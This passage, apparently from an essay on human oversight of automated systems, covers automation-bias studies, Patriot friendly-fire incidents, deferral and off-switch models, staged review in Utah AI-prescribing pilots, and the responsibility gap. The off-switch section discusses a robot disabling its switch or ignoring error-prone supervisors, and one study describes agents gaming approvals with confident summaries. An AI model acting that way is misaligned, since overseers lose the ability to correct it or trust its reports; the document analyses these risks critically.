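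A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measures the errors themselves. In May 2025, it gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, because people could check the advice in those rounds by looking carefully.

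| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians, but both groups often rejected correct advice, which can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

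The experiment may understate automation bias, because everyone had to give an answer before they saw the AI's. A supervisor who sees the robot's recommendation first has no answer of their own to defend. The civilians also had little skill to rely on, since 52% is barely better than guessing between two options.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

If people caught a machine's errors without adding many of their own, the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether they do in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

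In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of these came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the person and the AI did better together.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
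|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average it would have been better to use whichever of the two was stronger alone. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger. Adding AI improved on people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

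In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the task was identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, supervision will tend to get worse as robots get better, because fewer supervisors will be able to tell which of the robot's decisions are wrong.

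These results measure average performance, which treats all errors alike, so they do not prove that a robot that outperforms people should work alone. A weapon's supervisor is there mainly to prevent rare and terrible errors. A supervisor who wrongly stops ten lawful strikes and rightly stops one on a school lowers the weapon's accuracy but may still be well worth having. Whether supervisors are worth having in general depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does.

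Dividing the work may be better than having a person review everything. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and AI agents found and read the papers, with researchers checking samples of 30 at each stage. Still, the finding makes sense for a care robot. The robot could keep track of times and doses while the nurse finds out why a patient is refusing, which is better than asking her to check the robot's arithmetic.

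### The Patriot shootdowns

The laboratory results match what happened to Patriot crews during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the missile system shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. Patriot's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The Tornado's identification system, which should have responded to Patriot's electronic query, had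 a fault that the Tornado's crew did not know about. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

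After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later in the invasion, radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires by itself. A missile launched at the false target hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

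The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight, but either did not know or had forgotten that the order would start the attack. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so friendly aircraft would cause nearly a third of its alarms. An operator who knew only that the system was 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft would not know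 how often to doubt its alarms.

Long watches and fading skills made the operators' job harder. Hawley recalls a general asking how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks nobody can reasonably expect crews to stay that alert. Crews had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

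The Army should have expected this, because Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, an early version of *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Patriot operators were short of time because the threat moved fast. With Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters, critics say officers were short of time because there were so many targets and they were under pressure to approve them. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It described the army relying on AI-generated target lists, with officers reportedly approving a recommendation after about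 20 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, summarises the dispute.

The Israeli army denies this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its systems help human analysts without replacing them. It called the report's figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

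Even if that explanation is right, an officer can follow the procedure perfectly and still approve many wrong targets if commanders accept a low level of confidence. The number of wrong targets also depends on the size of the list. The Cove mentions 37,000 and 3,700 as possible numbers of targets, and 10% and 1% as possible error rates. The higher figures would mean 3,700 people wrongly on the list, and the lower ones 37.

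At 20 seconds a name, one officer would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to check a list of 37,000 names. At an hour a name, it would take more than 18 working years. An army that wants to use such a list quickly must therefore assign many more officers, shorten the checks or leave most of the names unused. In 20 seconds, an officer could confirm a detail or two but could hardly re-examine the intelligence behind a name. The most useful evidence would be how often officers rejected Lavender's recommendations and how often they were right to do so.

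### When supervision itself causes the decline

Supervising a machine may also make people worse at supervising it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise software agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf and ask for approval along the way.

The user of such an agent wants the task finished but is also supposed to check each step. The agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. After approving many requests, people stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, they also get less practice at the work they are supposed to be judging. The more a system does by itself, the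 less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add a newer concern. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired user who approves any confident summary teaches the agent to write confident summaries. The agent could then win more approvals without doing the task any better.

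The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of ability. Many of the studies Mitchell and colleagues cite concern people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise it. They reject the suggestion that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users only evaluate the results of a search, while an agent needs their permission to act. The distinction is fair, but a care robot that consults a nurse twice a day would tire her less than a coding agent that interrupts every minute. The greater danger is that, after a year of leaving routine refusals to the robot, the nurse will be out of practice when she has to handle a difficult one.

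In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies therefore give a false sense of security, let agencies adopt flawed algorithms, and help them avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

Patriot fits this argument well, although Green was writing about government decisions, not weapons. American policy had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but according to Hawley, nobody clearly defined it. Officials would insist they had met the requirement when they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Green's objection is strongest against rules like this, which require only that a person be present. An organisation would find it harder to hide behind a rule that required it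 to prove, before using a system, that its supervisors catch errors.

### Whether better conditions would help

Defenders of oversight reply that supervisors fail because organisations give them poor training, too little time, too much work and no real authority, and that organisations should improve these conditions. The evidence supports some of these improvements better than others.

Training probably helps. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for skill at the task and background in AI. But the study could not show that training was the reason, and the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, but Hawley thinks the courses were still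 too short and crews changed jobs before becoming proficient. So the Army has not really tried the training he recommends, in which crews would practice on hard cases until they learn when to trust the system.

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but supervisors don't always have it. Hawley accepts that a system facing many ballistic missiles at once may have to act almost alone. Supervisors can also fail to use the time they have. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a radio call to "stop shooting at us". According to the Navy's investigation, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Janes reports that the investigators also found a lack of integrated training.

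Supervisors need real authority and controls they understand. The officer in the F/A-18 case had plenty of authority, and a warning that ready launchers would fire immediately might have been more useful than giving him or her more. After that shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own. The units launched nothing more during the invasion, but no more enemy missiles came either, so nobody learned whether the new arrangement was fast enough to stop one.

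Another common proposal is to add a second supervisor. The Cove suggests requiring one for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. But in the F/A-18 case, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Three people looking at the same false track provide little more protection than one. A second supervisor needs separate information, or should at least record a judgement before seeing anyone else's. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that a single supervisor write down a decision before seeing the machine's.

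To keep the workload manageable, Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They would also remove targets that reward fast approvals and stop people from giving approvals they benefit from. These measures are sensible, but most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of work, and few organisations have tested them on people who supervise robots.

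They also propose that organisations plant known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them. A care home might slip 20 wrong recommendations into a nurse's queue over a few months and block the robot from carrying them out. If she caught 12, her catch rate would be 60%, though with so few errors the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The home should also count how many correct recommendations she rejected, because a nurse who refused everything would catch all 20. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to rate their staff. A nurse who feared for her job might then reject every doubtful recommendation, including the correct ones.

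## Calculating when the robot should ask a human

A care home can test its nurse by planting errors among the robot's recommendations and measuring how often she approves a wrong one and how often she rejects a correct one. Together with the robot's own error rate, these rates show whether requiring her approval reduces or increases errors.

### Whether approval pays

The comparison needs five quantities:

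- r, the robot's error rate
- a, the chance that the human approves a wrong choice
- b, the chance that the human overturns a right one
- c, the cost of asking and waiting
- L, the cost of an error

A robot that acts alone costs rL per decision on average. With a human approving each choice, an error happens if the robot is wrong and the human approves (probability ra), or if the robot is right and the human overturns its choice (probability (1 − r)b). The average cost is then L(ra + (1 − r)b) + c. If both kinds of error cost L, approval is worth having only if

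r(1 − a) > (1 − r)b + c/L

The left side is the rate of errors the human removes. The right side is the rate of errors the human adds, plus the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of an error.

Suppose the robot gets 2% of its choices wrong, the human overturns 1% of its correct choices, and asking has no other drawbacks. The table compares two supervisors over 10,000 decisions.

| | Approves 70% of wrong choices | Approves 30% of wrong choices |
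|---|---|---|
| Robot's errors | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that get past the human | 140 | 60 |
| Right choices the human overturns | 98 | 98 |
| Errors in total | 238 | 158 |
| Error rate | 2.38% | 1.58% |

The first supervisor raises the robot's 2% error rate and the second lowers it. With these numbers, a supervisor who approves 51% of the robot's wrong choices would leave the rate unchanged. The nurse who caught 12 of 20 planted errors approves about 40%, which would lower the rate to 1.78%. But twenty planted errors are too few to tell whether she helps, because her true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the error rate could rise to 2.26% or fall to 1.36%.

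Asking a human usually has some downside. The better supervisor prevents 42 errors in 10,000 decisions, so asking her to approve each decision is worthwhile only if an error is at least 238 times as bad as having to ask.

The more accurate a robot is, the harder it is for a human supervisor to improve on its choices. If the robot gets 0.5% of its choices wrong, a supervisor who overturns 1% of the right ones roughly doubles the error rate, even if she catches every mistake. In practice, a and b also change with the robot. A supervisor who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for them, and automation bias then raises a. The formula also assumes that a supervisor who overturns a wrong choice picks a right one instead, which is less likely with six options than with two.

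### Unequal and irreversible errors

Carrying out a wrong choice and overturning a right one seldom do the same damage. If the first costs L₁ and the second L₂, the condition becomes

r(1 − a)L₁ > (1 − r)bL₂ + c

In 10,000 decisions, the supervisor who approves 70% of wrong choices corrects 60 errors but overturns 98 correct choices. If asking her has no drawbacks, she is still worth consulting when a wrong choice does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct one. Decisions about using a weapon can easily meet that condition, though less easily in air defence, where wrongly holding fire can also kill people.

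Errors do less harm on average when people can undo them. Suppose an error does 100 units of harm if nobody corrects it, but staff discover and correct 90% of such errors in time, which reduces the total burden of each to 5 units. The average harm per error is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 units. The better supervisor's approval is then worth 0.06 units per decision, compared with 0.42 if nobody could undo the error. If the burden of asking is equivalent to 0.2 units of harm, the robot should ask before the irreversible action and take the reversible one without asking. A care robot might therefore ask before handing over a tablet but not before logging a refusal.

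Waiting for an answer can also cause irreversible harm. Someone walking towards a hole will not stop while the robot waits, so c may be larger than any harm the human could prevent. No experiment can determine L, because it depends on an ethical judgement about how bad it is to override a patient compared with letting her miss a dose.

### Asking only when unsure

The error rate r is an average over easy and hard cases. In selective deferral, the robot asks only about cases where it is unsure. Suppose it makes 1,000 choices and is unsure about 100 of them. It gets 15 of those 100 wrong and 5 of the other 900, so its overall error rate is again 2%. The supervisor is the one who approves 70% of wrong choices.

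| When the robot asks | Questions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 |
| Always | 1,000 | 23.8 |
| Only when unsure | 100 | 16.4 |

A supervisor who does harm by checking every case can therefore be useful if she checks only the doubtful ones. She might also read 100 questions more carefully than 1,000. If asking her has no drawbacks and all errors are equally bad, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 3.2%. Driverless cars that call a remote assistant in uncertain situations follow the same principle.

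A robot that uses only its own uncertainty to decide when to ask a human ignores whether the human is more likely to be right. "Learning to defer" addresses this by training a program on cases that record both the right answer and the human's answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the program can give one extra answer, "defer". Training rewards the right answer in every case, and also rewards "defer" in the cases that the human got right.

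One test used pictures from 100 classes. A standard image classifier got 79.3% of the pictures right. The "expert" was a simulation that was right 94% of the time on some classes and guessed at random on the rest, so asking it about those other classes would not help, even when the classifier had low confidence. Learning to defer beat a method based on confidence scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points when the expert was accurate on between 30 and 90 classes, and otherwise did about as well.

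That is a modest gain, but an older method failed completely in a similar test because it learned never to defer. The program eventually got almost every training example right, while the expert kept making the usual mistakes, so asking the expert never seemed worthwhile. A robot that judges its reliability by familiar cases could fail in the same way.

A real nurse is less consistent than a simulated expert, and her reliability may change during a night shift. Few care homes have thousands of a nurse's past decisions to train the system on. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the system also chooses which expert to ask and what information to send, with a penalty for each. A care robot might learn to send a photograph of a rash to a nurse and a list of medicines to a pharmacist.

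### KnowNo and its guarantee

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure needs a threshold for how unsure it must be, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a success rate even when confidence scores are unreliable. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows.

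1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability, which serves as its confidence.
3. The software keeps every option whose confidence is above the threshold.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human to choose.

In one example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

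To set the threshold, people label the right option in, say, 400 calibration cases. The software scores each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and, for a target success rate of 85%, takes the one in position 0.85 × (400 + 1), rounded up, which is the 341st. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2.

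This works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and in those cases the right option passes the threshold. Ren and colleagues set the threshold a little more strictly, to be 99% confident that their particular calibration set was good enough.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks a human more often. For tasks with several steps, the software scores each calibration case by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. Without this, an 85% success rate at each of three steps could mean only 61% for the task.

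Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot did jobs in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level. They adjusted that level so that both methods produced equally good plans.

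| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions, though it still asked for help on about two thirds of the kitchen tasks. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, it had to ask for help in 86% of cases to reach the target. Both language models are now long out of date. A current one should need less help, and the guarantee would work the same way.

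However, the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. The guarantee also holds only if the robot's description of the scene is correct and the human always answers correctly. If the human answered one question in ten wrongly, the kitchen robot's success rate could fall by almost seven percentage points.

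The 85% is also an average. A robot that succeeds in 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of rare ones meets the target if one case in ten is rare. If the rare cases involve medicines, the average hides the most serious failures. Designers could calibrate medicine cases separately, with a stricter target, but would then need enough labelled examples of them.

### When the robot is confidently wrong

Selective deferral cannot catch errors the robot makes confidently. In the example with 1,000 choices, even a perfect supervisor would not correct the 5 errors among the 900 choices the robot was sure of, because she would never see them.

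Calibration corrects only the overconfidence that appears in the calibration cases. If the model is often certain of the wrong bowl in those cases, the threshold drops and the robot asks more. But if a pharmacy changes its packaging after calibration, the robot may confidently mistake a heart medicine for a vitamin. Errors would then increase without the robot asking more questions, so a robot that seldom asks may be performing well or failing unnoticed.

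Asking the same model repeatedly is not enough either. Ren and colleagues also tried a method that put each question to the model 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. In some scenarios, the model never chose the right option.

A better safeguard is for people to check a random sample of the choices the robot was sure of. Designers can also list situations in which the robot must ask however confident it is, such as before the first dose of a new medicine. This would help the fasting patient who refuses her insulin, but only if someone had thought to include "the patient gives a medical reason" on the list. An independent check, such as a barcode on the medicine, would catch the packaging error even if the robot was sure of its choice.

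### The off-switch game

In all these systems, designers make the robot ask. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would better achieve its own goals by letting a human stop it. In their model, the robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

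For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. A rational human who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is worth +10.

| Robot's option | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | +6 |

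Waiting is best because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, though a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting.

Human error weakens this result, because the robot gains by asking only if the human errs less often than it would. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e on average, which beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 5%. Both cases use the approval formula with a and b equal to e and c = 0.

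Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of informed corrections, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections came at random.

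In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals a preference and the robot interprets it. If the human is not fully rational, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to keep its off switch.

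Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. They are right, but the reasoning is dangerous if the robot decides for itself whom to treat like a toddler. Supervisors make many mistakes, and a robot that knew this could conclude that it should ignore them. The game also leaves out other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with such sources might disable the switch, find out more, and only then decide whether to act. It would be safer for people to decide who may use the switch, and for engineers to put it beyond the robot's control. The game is still a good argument against building robots that are certain of their goals.

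### Proving a low error rate

All these calculations need an estimate of the robot's error rate, and low error rates are hard to prove. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of completing n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n.

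The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper warning that a lack of failures so far does not prove safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeats the warning for surgeons, who might assume that an operation is safe because it has not yet harmed a patient. A hundred flawless trials show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and it takes about 30,000 flawless trials to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

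If a care robot deals with ten refused doses a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000. The robot must also be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. A robot that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, compared with 74% for one that fails a tenth as often.

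The trials must also come from the same conditions as the robot's use. The rule requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. Thirty thousand runs in one test kitchen are not 30,000 independent trials of kitchens in general, and a software update may change the error rate and make the old trials irrelevant. For weapons, it is usually impossible to get enough trials. Patriot, for example, engaged enemy missiles only nine times in 2003.

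If the robot only has to match the 1.58% error rate it achieved with the better supervisor, 190 trials without an error are enough. But a robot with a true error rate of 1%, which is better than required, would have only a 15% chance of passing that test. A longer test that allows a few errors would give it a better chance.

A cautious estimate can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose a robot has made 50 choices without an error, and experience with similar robots suggests an error rate of about 2%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%. At 6%, the supervisor who approves 70% of wrong choices appears to lower the error rate to 5.1%, but at the more likely 2%, she raises it to 2.38%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper limits can backfire in this way when used in further calculations. They recommend an honest estimate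 based on everything one knows. The upper limit still matters when deciding whether to risk a disaster, but other decisions should use the best estimate.

### Withdrawing review in stages

Nobody can run enough trials before a system goes into use, so one solution is to start with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this on software that prescribes medicines. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed a program from Nolla Health to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the program examines photographs of the patient's face and chooses from eight creams and gels, and it describes three stages.

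| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before each prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every week, after the prescriptions have gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

In the first stage, two physicians review every prescription, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). To reach the next stage, the program's decisions must match the physicians' at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops". These are cases it must block or pass to a physician, including patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. A severe adverse event immediately restores full review, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

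One hundred cases is a small sample for testing these standards. Five disagreements would meet the 95% standard, but the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. Only patients who should trigger a hard stop test the requirement to miss none. If the first 100 patients included ten of these and the program caught them all, it could still be missing about a quarter of such patients. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but these were not patients using the app under the pilot's conditions.

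This may be enough for acne creams, because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a physician who finds a mistake a week later can change the treatment. The state office accepts less risk where an error would do more harm or be harder to undo, in line with the cost formula.

The last stage is better at measuring errors than at preventing them. If physicians check 100 of 1,000 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong, they have a 37% chance of seeing no errors. Even when they see one, about nine out of ten wrong prescriptions go unchecked. But sampling includes prescriptions to which the program assigned high confidence, which selective deferral would miss.

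An earlier Utah pilot, which began in January 2026, provides some data on how people and software disagree. A program from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and physicians still check every renewal. In the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest.

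A second physician then reviewed these objections and usually disagreed with the first. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the second physicians were right, the first physicians had objected to about 6% of the program's good renewals, while 3% of its renewals were wrong. Human review would then have added about twice as many errors as it removed. Review could still be worthwhile, because asking for a laboratory result usually does much less harm than renewing the wrong medicine.

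However, the second physicians may have been wrong, and the company's own physicians supplied the data. The published results also can't be used to estimate a, the chance of approving a wrong choice, because second physicians reviewed only the objections. To estimate a, the state would need someone who had not seen the first physician's decisions to review some of the renewals that physician had approved.

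Utah has since tightened one of its conditions. Doctronic first had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before moving to lighter review, but now must complete 250 in each group of medicines, so that good results with common medicines can't hide poor results with rarer ones. A third company, Legion Health, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Even 1,000 cases without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%.

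A care home could phase out human review of a robot's decisions in the same way, one kind at a time. It might first let the robot repeat reminders without approval, while a nurse still approved every change to the timing of a dose. The second stage, in which people review every decision afterwards, suits only actions they can still correct, such as setting a reminder schedule, which a nurse can cancel the next morning if it is wrong. Reviewing a military strike afterwards may help a commander learn from it but cannot undo it.

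## Who is responsible when no human decides

Suppose a care home withdraws human review in this way, and its robot then makes half as many mistakes with refused medicines as the nurses did. One night the robot logs a refusal that it should have reported, and the resident dies. The home can show her daughter that more residents would have died under human review. The daughter may believe this and still ask who is answerable for her mother's death. If a nurse had made the mistake, the daughter could at least have asked the nurse why.

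### The responsibility gap

The problem got its name from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and to choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the result, and therefore has control and is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

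No manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, but he thinks it unrealistic to give the machines up.

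The argument hardly applies to Arkin's governor, whose rules anyone can read and correct. It applies better to a language model, because even its makers cannot predict its verdict on a particular refusal. But the lift's manufacturer knew that the lift would sometimes make mistakes, since it learned by trial and error. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Most replies to him build on this kind of responsibility, for taking a foreseeable risk.

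### Programmer, commander, machine

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, used a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI correctly identifies the scene but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow considers each possible defendant in turn.

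The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. And the more the weapon learns for itself, the less they can predict or control it. Blaming them in that case would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike artillery, chooses its own targets. If the weapon really does make that choice, the officer would be punished for a decision she did not control.

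The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer, in a way that would oblige us to compensate it if it turned out to be innocent. No foreseeable robot could suffer in this way. One that could would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would still put someone at risk. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, add that the culprit might be hard to identify, because the accused robot could be one of many exact copies or have received new software after the attack.

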